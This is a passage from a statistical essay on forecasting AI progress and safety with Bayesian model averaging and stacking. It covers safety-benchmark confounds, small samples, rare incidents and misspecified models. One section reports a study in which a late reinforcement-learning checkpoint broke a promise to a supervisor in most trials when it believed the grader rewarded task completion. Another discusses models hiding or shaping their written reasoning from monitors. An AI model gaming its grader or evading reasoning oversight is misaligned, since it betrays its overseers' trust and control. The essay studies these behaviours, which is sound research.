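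|---|---|---|---|
| Telling unsafe agent records from harmless ones | Wang and colleagues | 20 | +0.71 and +0.49, on the two knowledge tests |
| Recognising harmless records as harmless | Wang and colleagues | 20 | +0.16 and +0.07 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | Wang and colleagues | 21, then 40 | −0.44, then −0.16 |
| Refusing harmful requests under jailbreak prompts | Wang and colleagues | 21, then 41 | +0.08, then +0.34 |
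| Safety and trustworthiness in education | *ELBench* | 9 | −0.35 |

The first two rows come from the same test scored differently, so the choice of metric can decide whether capability looks important. The definition of capability matters too. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. Its capability measure was the Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had treated as a safety outcome.

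Greater capability can also lower a safety score without any change in what a system will attempt. AgentHarm, a benchmark in the audit by Wang and colleagues, scores how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small system with one of the lowest knowledge scores, ranked safest of 18 systems by this measure. On the other test, it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless.

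A forecaster should include capability in every model, or at least give it a high prior inclusion probability, but controlling for a single capability score does not remove all confounding. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten systems in ten languages. Across the 100 system-language pairs, higher knowledge scores went with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). Subtracting each system's average and each language's average left a correlation of −0.03. Skill in a particular language therefore explains little of the difference in safety, and the original correlation came from other differences between systems and between languages.

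The developer may explain some of the remaining variation. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge scores, the developer still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ranks on the blackmail scenarios and over half on jailbreaks. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) similarly found that refusal behaviour differs more between families of AI systems than between generations or sizes within a family, which suggests that post-training matters more than scale. But systems from one developer often share a style of alignment training, so a regression may not be able to separate the effect of that training from the effects of everything else the developer does.

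### A regression that comes close to BMA

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* is the closest of the safety studies here to a regression over candidate predictors. This 2026 study examines what predicts how closely AI systems match human judgements in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Agreement with people in such dilemmas is a narrow kind of safety, but the design is useful because it fits four regressions, each with one more term than the last, and allows for differences between families of systems.

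The published fit statistics imply about 75 observations, and they are enough to calculate BIC weights with equal priors:

| Predictors in the model | p-value of the added term | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Size | – | 0.41 |
| Size, release date | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Size, release date, reasoning | 0.007 | 0.22 |
| Size, release date, reasoning, size × reasoning | 0.025 | 0.31 |

The significance tests favour the last regression, but BMA gives the most weight to the regression on size alone. The inclusion probability of reasoning is 0.54, barely above its prior of 0.5. This is because both regressions with reasoning also include release date, which adds a penalty and explains almost nothing.

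Adding versions of the regressions with reasoning that leave out release date gives six candidate models. If release date adds as little to the regressions with reasoning as it does to the one with size alone, the inclusion probability of reasoning rises from a prior of 0.67 to 0.91, and that of release date falls from a prior of 0.5 to 0.11. A chain of regressions works for testing terms one at a time, but averaging also needs the combinations that the chain skips.

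### Experiments on a single training run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used a controlled comparison to study reward-seeking, the tendency of an AI system to do what it expects its grader to reward. They fine-tuned two copies of the same system on synthetic documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards a behaviour and another authority, such as the developer, wants the opposite. The other set reverses the two. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates of the behaviour in the two copies, the measure is

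$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the system favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint to study coding style on 14 evaluations. The gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

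In a separate test, the system was asked to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then given a task that it could finish only by using that tool. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The odds of breaking the promise were therefore 68 times as high with the task-completion documents as with the honesty documents late in training, but only about twice as high early on.

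The two copies of a checkpoint differ only in their documents, so comparing them gives good evidence that the described reward affects behaviour. The evidence that reinforcement learning increased the effect is somewhat weaker, because other things also changed during the run. Højmark and colleagues checked several alternatives, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the trend. But the four checkpoints provide only four values for the amount of reinforcement learning, all from one developer, and making more copies of them would not add any. The result justifies a higher prior inclusion probability for reinforcement learning in a model of reward-seeking, but it cannot provide a coefficient for other developers' systems.

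Different parts of training can also affect different parts of a safety property. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines whether people can oversee an AI system by reading its written reasoning. It uses two proxies: how well the system solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what the written reasoning contains. Better text prediction after pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and AI-generated training data could increase the second. Both abilities make oversight harder, so merging the proxies into one score could obscure which predictor matters for which ability.

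These findings are about stages of training, and OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect. A regression across developers would need comparable figures from each. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish and found that none discloses all four indicators the paper recommends.

Controlled comparisons can also contradict a regression across systems. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests how AI systems respond to questions about things that do not exist. Reasoning systems made up answers more often than other systems, but giving the same system a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate. In *HalluWorld* (2026), more reasoning also had almost no effect. GPT-5.5's rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum. Older systems showed larger effects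 on some factual tests. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), longer reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's rate by over 15% on one test but lowered Grok-3 mini's by 4.4%.

An indicator for reasoning systems could have a high inclusion probability in a model of fabricated answers even if longer reasoning has no effect on fabrication, because the indicator is also a proxy for how developers train those systems.

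### Few AI systems to compare

Wang and colleagues first saw a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven systems, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 systems. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even starting from all 18, leaving out one developer's systems could move the correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39.

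The sample shrinks further because it can include only systems whose predictor values are known. Ren and colleagues could find or estimate training compute for only 21 of their 26 chat systems. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of fabrication in computer code, used 17 open-weight systems and no closed ones, partly because the sizes of open-weight systems are public.

With 18 systems and one candidate predictor, the BIC-type weight gives these inclusion probabilities, starting from 0.5:

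| Correlation in the sample | Posterior inclusion probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 |

Suppose a safety measure has a true correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, which would be a useful effect. Its inclusion probability would still be 0.25 or less in about one sample in five. Wang and colleagues estimate that a standard significance test on their 18 systems would detect a correlation of that size only about 35% of the time. A low inclusion probability from such a sample is therefore no reason to drop the measure.

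A safeguard can also look useless because of where developers apply it. Suppose it halves the rate of fabricated answers, but developers use it only on systems that would otherwise fabricate 20% of the time. Those systems end up at 10%. If the systems without the safeguard also fabricate 10% of the time, the two groups look identical, and more data of the same kind would push the safeguard's inclusion probability towards zero. Including capability in the model fixes this only if capability captures what made the first group riskier.

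### Tests that change between releases

Safety tests change often, partly because AI systems improve until the tests can no longer distinguish them. When Wang and colleagues used a single well-known jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 systems refused every request, so the test could not rank those 11 against each other. Averaging over three prompts left no system with a perfect score. Tests also change because developers improve their methods. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's datasets for testing written reasoning, along with a new filter to reduce the effect of noisy items. Scores with and without such a filter may not be comparable.

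Suppose system A fabricates 12% of its answers on the old version of a test, and the newer system C fabricates 15% on the new version. System B took both versions and fabricated 8% of its answers on the old one and 20% on the new one, so the new version multiplies the odds of fabrication by about 2.9. Dividing C's odds by the same factor gives an estimated 6% on the old version, half of A's rate, although C's raw rate is higher. Without B, the regression could not separate the change of test from the change of system, because no system would have taken both versions. Several shared systems are better than one, since B might be unusually bad at the new questions.

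A safety score can change in meaning even when the test stays the same. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude systems refused fewer requests than their predecessors. The rating scale put refusals in its least harmful category, so a system that refuses less can score as more harmful even if its answers are no worse than before. Forecasters should model refusals and the harmfulness of answers separately.

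### When almost nothing has gone wrong

For serious incidents, the outcome may be only whether a system has had one, and the answer is nearly always no. Logistic regression, the usual method for such outcomes, sets the log-odds of an incident to $\alpha+\beta x$. Suppose $x$ is one for systems trained with heavy reinforcement learning and zero for the rest, and that two of the eight systems in the first group have had an incident but none of the 12 in the second have.

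The best-fitting rate in the second group is zero, whose log-odds are minus infinity, so the best-fitting $\beta$ is infinite. If the first group's rate stays at its best-fitting value of 25%, the likelihood as a fraction of its maximum is

$$\left(1+\tfrac{1}{3}e^{-\beta}\right)^{-12}$$

This is 0.97 at $\beta=5$ and almost 1 at $\beta=10$. The two values fit the data almost equally well, although $\beta=5$ means that heavy reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of an incident by about 150 and $\beta=10$ means that it multiplies them by about 22,000. When software reports a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error, this problem is usually the cause.

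A prior makes the estimate finite but also largely determines it. A simple choice is a beta prior for each group's rate, which works like adding a few imaginary systems to each group, equally split between incidents and no incidents. Højmark and colleagues add one of each to avoid infinite log-odds when a behaviour occurs in 0% or 100% of samples.

| Imaginary incidents and non-incidents added to each group | Estimated odds ratio | Inclusion probability, from a prior of 0.5 |
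|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 42 | 0.77 |

All three priors look harmless, and each is applied to the same 20 systems. The forecaster should report several priors and, where possible, switch to a more informative outcome, such as the number of near misses or the failure rate on a test.

### Decisions when mistakes are costly

A developer deciding whether to adopt a safety measure needs more than its inclusion probability. Suppose a serious failure would cost $500 million and has a 4% chance of happening. An extra safeguard costs $1 million. BMA gives it an inclusion probability of 0.25, and the models that include it predict that it halves the chance of failure, to 2%. The expected saving is

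$$0.25\times 0.02\times \$500\text{ million}=\$2.5\text{ million}$$

The safeguard probably does nothing, but it is still worth buying because its inclusion probability is above 0.10. An analyst who kept only predictors with inclusion probabilities above 0.5 would have rejected it.

The average forecast is enough for this calculation because the expected loss is proportional to the chance of failure. Other decisions need the whole distribution. Suppose models with 75% of the weight predict one serious incident next year, and the rest predict nine. A response team with capacity for five incidents could handle the average of three, but it has roughly a one-in-four chance of facing nine.

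## When every candidate model is wrong

BMA's formulas assume that one of the candidate models generated the data and that the analyst doesn't know which one. This is almost certainly false in AI forecasting, where nobody believes that capability is exactly linear in log compute and release date. A better choice of weights can help only if the models are wrong in different ways.

### Closed, complete and open sets

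In a 1994 book, the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted candidate sets into three types. A closed set contains the true model, although the analyst doesn't know which one it is. With a complete set, the analyst has a true model in mind but leaves it out, perhaps because it is too slow to compute or too hard to explain. With an open set, the analyst knows the true model is missing and can't write it down. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) lists lack of time, expertise or computing power among the reasons an analyst can't write down the true model.

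If a forecaster tests BMA on invented data, the candidate set is closed when it includes the equation that produced the data. If the forecaster instead uses a few regressions to approximate a detailed simulation of the AI industry, the set is complete, as long as the simulation is treated as the truth. The set is open when the data are records of real AI systems.

Statisticians distinguish complete from open sets in different ways, as Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) note in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, call a set open only if nobody can conceive of a true model. By that standard AI progress might count as complete, since we can imagine a full account of every experiment and training run even though we can't write it down. The distinction matters mostly for theorems,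 which have to refer to some true process.

### Why the weight ends up on one model

Let $q$ be the true distribution of the data and $p_j$ the distribution that model $j$ predicts. The usual measure of how far the model is from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}_j = E\left[\ln q(y) - \ln p_j(y)\right]$$

The average runs over data from the true process, and the unit is the nat, a unit of natural logarithm. When we compare two models, the term for the true process cancels, and the log of the Bayes factor is roughly

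$$\ln\frac{p(D\mid M_1)}{p(D\mid M_2)} \approx n\,(\mathrm{KL}_2-\mathrm{KL}_1)$$

An advantage of 0.05 nats per observation means that model 1 typically gives each observation about 5% more probability than model 2. From equal priors, the odds in favour of model 1 are about 3 to 1 after 20 observations and 22,000 to 1 after 200. The penalty for extra predictors doesn't prevent this, because it grows with the logarithm of $n$ while the total advantage grows in proportion to $n$. In the worked example with 40 AI systems, release date alone beats compute alone by about 0.026 nats per system, which gives odds of 2.8 to 1. With 200 systems and the same fits, the odds would be about 170 to 1.

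The odds between two models depend only on the difference between their distances from the truth. A model that is 5.00 nats from the truth beats one at 5.05 by the same odds as a model at 0.10 beats one at 0.15. A posterior probability of 99.99% in an open set therefore means the model is probably the closest in the set, but it could still be a bad model. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review by Jewson (2026), points out that more data generally doesn't reduce the harm from a wrong model.

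The favoured model is sometimes no closer to the truth than its rival. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) considers a fair coin and two models, one that gives heads a 40% chance and one that gives it 60%. The models are equally wrong, so ideally each would have a posterior probability of 50%. But chance alone pushes the log odds further from zero as the tosses accumulate. After 1,000 tosses, one model has a posterior probability above 99% in about 73% of datasets, and after a million tosses, this happens in about 99% of them.

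When Yang and Zhu moved the first model to 42%, making it slightly less wrong, the worse model still got more than 99% of the posterior probability in 14.8% of datasets with 1,000 tosses. The better model eventually wins, but the worse one gets this much support in more than 1% of datasets until there are over 11,000 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that BMA "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". This overconfidence appeared only when the two models erred in opposite directions, and not when they were at 40% and 42%, where the better one won.

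Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same pattern in real research. A well-known macroeconomics study had compared nine versions of a model of the economy, and one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and recalculated the probabilities. Some version exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but five different versions reached that level in at least one resample. The economists had kept using their base version, whose probability was 0.01.

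Oelrich and colleagues showed that, for linear regressions, the log Bayes factor varies most between samples when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they have many coefficients that they don't share, and when they understate the noise in the data. Models built from subsets of the same few predictors overlap a lot, so they are less at risk of this instability. A set that mixes different accounts of AI progress, such as a time-horizon trend and a simulation of the research process, is more at risk.

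### Stacking

Stacking drops the question of which model is true and looks for the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate. The analyst removes observation $i$, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability $p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$ that model $k$ gives to the missing observation. After doing this for each observation in turn, the analyst chooses weights to maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(\sum_{k} w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)\right)$$

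where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The sum over models sits inside the logarithm, so this scores the mixture as a whole. A model can earn weight by covering cases that the others predict badly, even if it does worse on average.

Suppose two models predict 100 outcomes. Model A gives a probability of 0.8 to 52 of the outcomes that occurred and 0.2 to the other 48, and model B does the reverse. Neither has coefficients to estimate, so leaving an observation out changes nothing. The Bayes factor is

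$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{52-48} = 4^4 = 256$$

With equal priors, BMA gives A a weight of 256/257, or 99.6%. Stacking maximises $52\ln(0.2+0.6w)+48\ln(0.8-0.6w)$, where $w$ is the weight on A. The maximum is at $0.2+0.6w=0.52$, so $w$ is 0.32/0.6, or 53%.

If new data have the same 52–48 split, the stacked forecast gives a typical outcome a probability of 0.50 and BMA gives it 0.41 (both are geometric means). BMA scores worse because it is nearly certain of A, and A is badly wrong 48% of the time. Small changes in the data also move the two sets of weights very differently:

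| Outcomes that favour A, out of 100 | BMA weight on A | Stacking weight on A |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.4% | 47% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 52 | 99.6% | 53% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 100% |

If each outcome is equally likely to favour either model, BMA puts more than 99% of the weight on one of them in about three quarters of samples of this size. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the same probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, to show how an analyst can become strongly convinced that one of two equally bad models is better.

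Stacking also gives all its weight to A when A is right, as in the last row. However, it can't produce a forecast outside the range of its candidates' forecasts. If 90 of the 100 outcomes favoured A, the best forecast would be 0.9, but no mixture of 0.8 and 0.2 can exceed 0.8.

### How well stacking works

Yao and colleagues tested stacking on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. Their eight candidate models had the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8. BMA converged on the model with mean 3 as the data grew. Stacking combined several models and predicted new data better, except with extremely small samples. It still couldn't reproduce the true distribution. For example, a mixture of 60% of the model at 3 and 40% of the model at 4 has the right mean, but its variance is 1.24 instead of 1.

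The next experiment kept the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of the model with mean 4. Each copy had its own prior probability, so BMA gave that model more total weight and predicted worse. Stacking barely changed, because a copy adds nothing new to the mixture. This makes stacking attractive for AI forecasting, where several candidate models may be near-copies of one another.

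A second test used regressions in which the outcome depended on 15 predictors. Each of the 15 candidate models contained only one predictor, so the set was open. Stacking predicted best at nearly every sample size. BMA beat the methods that select a single model, but its lead disappeared as its weights concentrated on one model. In a closed version of the test, the largest model contained all the predictors, and most methods found that model with enough data. BMA didn't, because its marginal likelihoods depended on loose priors for the coefficients.

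The single-predictor test also shows a limit of stacking. When the effects of several causes add up, a mixture of single-cause models produces a forecast distribution with the wrong shape. In the worked example, an even mixture of the compute-only and release-date-only models has the same average forecast as the model with both predictors, 0.75, but it splits its probability evenly between 0.5 and 1.0. Yao and colleagues prefer to fit one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, and recommend stacking when that is impractical.

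The evidence for stacking is weaker in small samples, which AI forecasters usually have. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, generated data from 20 predictors, drew ten regressions at random with one to five predictors each, and repeated this 1,000 times. With very few observations, stacking predicted clearly worse than weights that, like BMA's, rise exponentially with each model's score. With up to 200 observations, stacking predicted better.

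Vassend's own method starts from weights that penalise models for "optimism", the gap between how well a model fits the data used to estimate it and how well it predicts new data. It then moves away from those weights only as far as the fit of the mixture justifies. It had the best score on nine of 12 real datasets, and in a simulation its weights were steadier than those of the other two methods. However, its average log score was only slightly better than stacking's (0.337 against 0.341, where lower is better). The method is worth trying on AI data, but it should not be expected to change the forecast much.

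Yao and colleagues also warn that their fast approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation becomes poor with fewer than five observations per coefficient. A model with six predictors, a constant and an error variance has eight unknowns, so 40 AI systems would be barely enough. The forecaster can instead refit the models exactly, which takes little computation for linear regressions. The forecaster also needs to leave out all systems from the same family together, because any that remain in the data will make the scores too good.

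Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compare BMA with stacking on small samples in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*. They had an AI system write 250 statistical models for each of three problems, such as predicting hurricane losses by US county, and fitted the usable ones to data from 20 counties. BMA put 0.998 to 1.000 of the weight on a single model each time. A version of stacking that penalizes departures from the BMA weights split nearly all the weight between two models.

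But the predictions for ten other counties were almost equally good. In the hurricane problem, stacking gave almost no weight to the model that BMA had chosen, yet the scores differed by less than 0.02. So the two methods can put their weight on completely different models and still forecast about equally well. Bhide and colleagues caution that the result depends on which models the AI system wrote.

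*Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) similarly finds that predictions vary more when the candidates exclude the true model than when they include it, but stay broadly comparable. The true model in that test belonged to the same family as the candidates, so they were only mildly wrong.

Stacking also has some theoretical support. Zulj and colleagues prove that, for certain linear regressions, stacking eventually predicts at least as well as the best single candidate. Le and Clarke show that in complete sets the stacking weights also minimise the expected loss in the long run. Both results apply to large samples from an unchanging process, so they are of little help with 40 AI systems or a slowdown in compute.

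Stacking has a drawback for anyone who wants to know what drives progress. Its weights aren't probabilities, so adding them up doesn't give inclusion probabilities. In an example on households that switch wells in Bangladesh, Yao and colleagues found that stacking gave a simple model 9% of the weight, even though the more flexible model that had most of the weight contained it as a special case. The simple model got this weight because it smoothed out an odd bend in the flexible one, so the 9% isn't the chance that the simple model is true.

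### The case for keeping BMA

The main objection to BMA in an open set is that it makes no sense to assign a prior probability to a model that everyone knows is false. Steel replies that the prior can express which models are likely to be "useful proxies" for the process that generated the data. On this reading, a prior of 0.5 for the compute model is a judgement that it will probably be the best approximation in the set. Steel also quotes the statistician Edward George, who argued that averaging helps even when the whole class of models is wrong, because a mixture can come closer to the truth than any of its members.

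Steel's reply answers the objection about priors, and most forecasters probably already think of their models this way. But Bayes' theorem still updates the weights as if one model were exactly right, so the weights will usually favor the leading proxy too strongly. George's argument holds as long as several models keep substantial weight, but with a lot of data, BMA drops all but one, and the benefit of mixing disappears.

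BMA is easier to defend with 40 systems and closely matched models than with 800 systems. In the worked example, no model has more than 38% of the weight, so the average still draws on several models. A forecaster can compute both BMA and stacking weights and compare the resulting forecasts. If BMA puts 99% of the weight on one model and stacking spreads it across several, the 99% shouldn't be presented as a headline result.

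### A variable that every model omits

Both methods can only combine the models they are given. This limitation causes the most trouble when every model omits a variable that influences the outcome and is related to the predictors.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes such a variable, the quality of a developer's algorithms. In the equation that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress, algorithms improve at a steady pace and are equally good for every developer in a given year. In reality, some developers have better algorithms than others, and they probably decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in smaller experiments. Algorithm quality then affects both the compute and the result, and no dataset records it.

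Whitfill simplifies the equation to training data alone:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta\ln D - \tau\,(Y-Y_0) - \beta\,\varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the AI system's prediction error, $D$ is the amount of training text and $Y$ is the year. The hidden term $\varepsilon$ is how much better the developer's algorithms are than the average for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is $r=\tau/\beta$. Because $\varepsilon$ tends to be correlated with $D$, a regression that omits $\varepsilon$ attributes some of its effect to $D$.

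Let $\kappa$ be the yearly growth of $\ln D$, and let $s$ be the amount by which hidden quality rises with each unit of $\ln D$ among systems released at the same time. Whitfill's result for large samples then simplifies to

$$\hat r = \frac{r - s\,\kappa}{1+s}$$

Suppose the true rate is 0.5 a year and training data grow at 1.0 a year, both in natural logarithms. The regression estimate of the rate is then 0.25 if $s=0.2$ and 0.875 if $s=-0.2$.

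Either sign of $s$ is plausible. Developers with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which makes $s$ positive and hides some of the progress. But a developer with better algorithms may not need a huge dataset to lead the field, and so not collect one, which makes $s$ negative and exaggerates progress.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated outcomes for the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Over the whole range of correlations, the estimate was up to four times too high or too low, according to Whitfill's summary of the note, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The size of these errors depends on how much hidden quality varies between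 developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

A more speculative calculation compares two estimates of $\beta$. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a value of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from their historical data. The formula for the rate of progress divides by $\beta$, so if the experiments are right and nothing else changes, the historical estimate of that rate is about nine times too high. Algorithmic efficiency would then double roughly every six years instead of every eight months.

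Selection alone seems unlikely to have shrunk $\beta$ from 0.37 to 0.04, because $s$ would have to be about −0.89. An AI system with ten times as much training data as its contemporaries would then have algorithms only about an eighth as efficient, which is hard to believe as a general pattern. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and says that the two estimates could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the systems in their data. The direction and size of the bias are both unknown, which is already a problem for a forecaster who needs to separate the effects of compute and algorithms.

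Averaging doesn't help, because $\varepsilon$ is missing from every model. In the worked example, the forecast of 0.75 comes from crediting compute with half of past growth. The same algebra applies with compute in place of data. If $s$ is 0.25, the true contribution of compute is 0.4, and the forecast should be 0.80. If $s$ is −0.25, the true contribution and the correct forecast are both 0.67. The fits and posterior probabilities are the same in each case, so the BMA output doesn't distinguish them. The variance between models doesn't include this error either.

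Held-out data don't reveal the problem. As long as developers keep choosing compute in the same way, the amount of compute carries information about hidden quality, and the biased coefficient predicts the next system best. Stacking would therefore favor models that use it. The coefficient fails when compute changes for some other reason, such as a chip shortage, which is the case the forecaster wants to know about.

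Whitfill suggests either running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an instrument, an outside event that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A delay in connecting a data centre to the power grid might qualify. Including an indicator for each developer, as Mertens and colleagues do in their regression, removes a developer's constant advantages but not those that vary from one system to the next. Of the methods that use public data, the within-family comparisons described earlier probably come closest to an experiment.

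### Partial remedies

A forecaster can first look for signs that the models are failing. In a posterior predictive check, the forecaster repeatedly draws coefficients from the fitted model's posterior, simulates a new dataset, and calculates a statistic that matters for the question, then compares the simulated values with the value from the real data. In *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024) add such checks to stacking in a study of reading scores, and run them separately within groups of students.

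For AI data, a useful statistic would be the average error on the five newest systems. If only 10 of 1,000 simulated datasets have newest systems that beat the fitted trend by as much as the real ones do, the models are probably missing a recent speed-up. Separate checks for each developer could reveal know-how that the predictors don't capture.

Nold and colleagues note that the check uses the data twice, to fit the model and to test it, so the analyst has to choose statistics that can still reveal a conflict between model and data. A model can also pass every check and be wrong about the effect of compute. The regression with hidden algorithm quality, for example, matches past data very well and is wrong only about why capability rose.

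When a check fails, the natural response is to add models, such as the curves and interactions described earlier. This works when the forecaster can name what is missing and has data on it. A very flexible curve can fit almost any history, but that fit doesn't show what would happen if compute growth halved. Jewson similarly warns against giving up a model's structure or interpretability for flexibility, and adds that even very complex models can be wrong.

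Another option is to widen the forecast. Jewson describes a family of methods that raise the likelihood to a power below one, which gives the data less weight and widens the posterior. Applied to model weights in the example with 100 outcomes, a power of 0.5 reduces the Bayes factor from 256 to 16 and A's weight from 99.6% to 94%. A power of 0.1 reduces A's weight to 64%. Several methods exist for choosing the power, but a single value can't generally correct the uncertainty of every coefficient.

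Widening an interval also leaves its centre roughly unchanged. If hidden algorithm quality has moved the forecast from 0.67 to 0.75, a wider interval is more likely to include 0.67, but the best guess is still wrong. The AI Futures adjustments for unknown errors move the centre too, though they rest on judgement. A forecaster could at least use past forecasts to set the width. If past errors were typically twice as large as the stated uncertainty implied, doubling the standard deviation is a reasonable start.

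The last option is to reserve some probability, say 10%, for a model that nobody has written down, and divide the other 90% among the named models. But Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the data under each model, and an unspecified model doesn't provide one. Forecasters therefore can't tell whether a surprising result should raise the reserve to 15% or to 60%.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which averages over theories of consciousness, considered reserving some probability for an "Unknown Theory X". It rejected the idea because nobody could say what prior the theory should have or what it would predict. The paper treats its results as an assessment under current theories only, and expects its more general theories to cover some of the missing ones.

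*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), on a theory in particle physics, gives explicit priors to alternatives that nobody has thought of. It ties each alternative to a particular piece of evidence it would explain, which gives the alternative some content. The priors are still matters of opinion, and the analysis compares imaginary physicists who give different amounts of credence to the unknown alternatives.

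Leaving the reserve at 10% whatever happens assumes that the data were exactly as probable under the unknown model as under the average of the named ones. That assumption is least believable when all the named models have just failed. The forecaster could instead give the reserve a vague prediction. Suppose the named models together predict a gain of 7 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the reserve spreads its probability evenly from −5 to 25 points. A gain of 8 would lower the reserve from 10% to about 3%, and a gain of 15 would raise it to about 49%. If the range were twice as wide, the gain of 15 would raise it only to 33%. Data can now change the reserve's weight, but the reserve has become one more candidate model, with a loose prior that affects the answer.

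Probability reserved for an unknown model can still bound the forecast, even though that model makes no prediction. If the named models give an 80% chance of reaching a milestone by 2030 and the reserve is 10%, the overall chance is at least 72%, if the milestone is impossible under the unknown model, and at most 82%, if it is certain. The size of the reserve is a judgement, so the forecaster should publish it separately from the 80% and let readers substitute their own.

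## When the drivers of progress change

BMA treats all the observations as results of one process with fixed coefficients. Suppose training compute drove most progress until 2023 and reinforcement learning has driven most of it since. A regression on the whole period would then give each predictor an average effect that is wrong both before and after the change. More data would make that average more precise, but no more useful for predicting next year. AI progress increasingly looks non-stationary, meaning that its drivers or their effects change over time.

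### Three kinds of change

A predictor's effect can change, for example if better algorithms make each tenfold increase in compute produce larger gains. A new driver can also appear. The clearest recent example is reinforcement learning, which has driven gains in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Finally, a variable can stop measuring what it used to measure.

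A change in what a variable measures is easy to miss, because nothing in the dataset looks wrong. Suppose capability depends on all the compute used in training, but the dataset records only the initial run. At first, post-training uses 1% as much compute as the initial run. The initial run then grows tenfold, while post-training grows to match it. Total training compute has grown almost 20-fold, or 1.3 tenfold steps, but the dataset shows only one step. The coefficient on recorded compute comes out about 30% too large, although the effect of compute hasn't changed. If the two kinds of training then grow at the same rate, a forecaster who uses the inflated coefficient will expect too much progress.

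| What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of a predictor | Better algorithms raise the value of extra compute | Let the coefficient vary over time |
| The set of drivers | Reinforcement learning becomes a major source of gains | Add a predictor for it |
| What a variable measures | Recorded compute omits a growing share of training | Measure total compute |

All of these changes can bend a capability trend upwards, so the trend alone can't tell a forecaster which remedy to use.

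### Growth determinants from one period to the next

Most BMA studies of economic growth cover a single period, from 1960 to the 1990s. Bruns and Ioannidis (2020), in *Determinants of economic growth: Different time different answer?*, repeated the analysis on overlapping periods up to 2010, using 63 countries and 37 variables. To guard against instability from noisy data, they used a hyper-g prior and required every model to include initial income and indicators for four regions. Each of the other 32 variables had a prior inclusion probability of 0.22.

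| Inclusion probability | 1960–1995 | 1965–2000 | 1970–2005 | 1975–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
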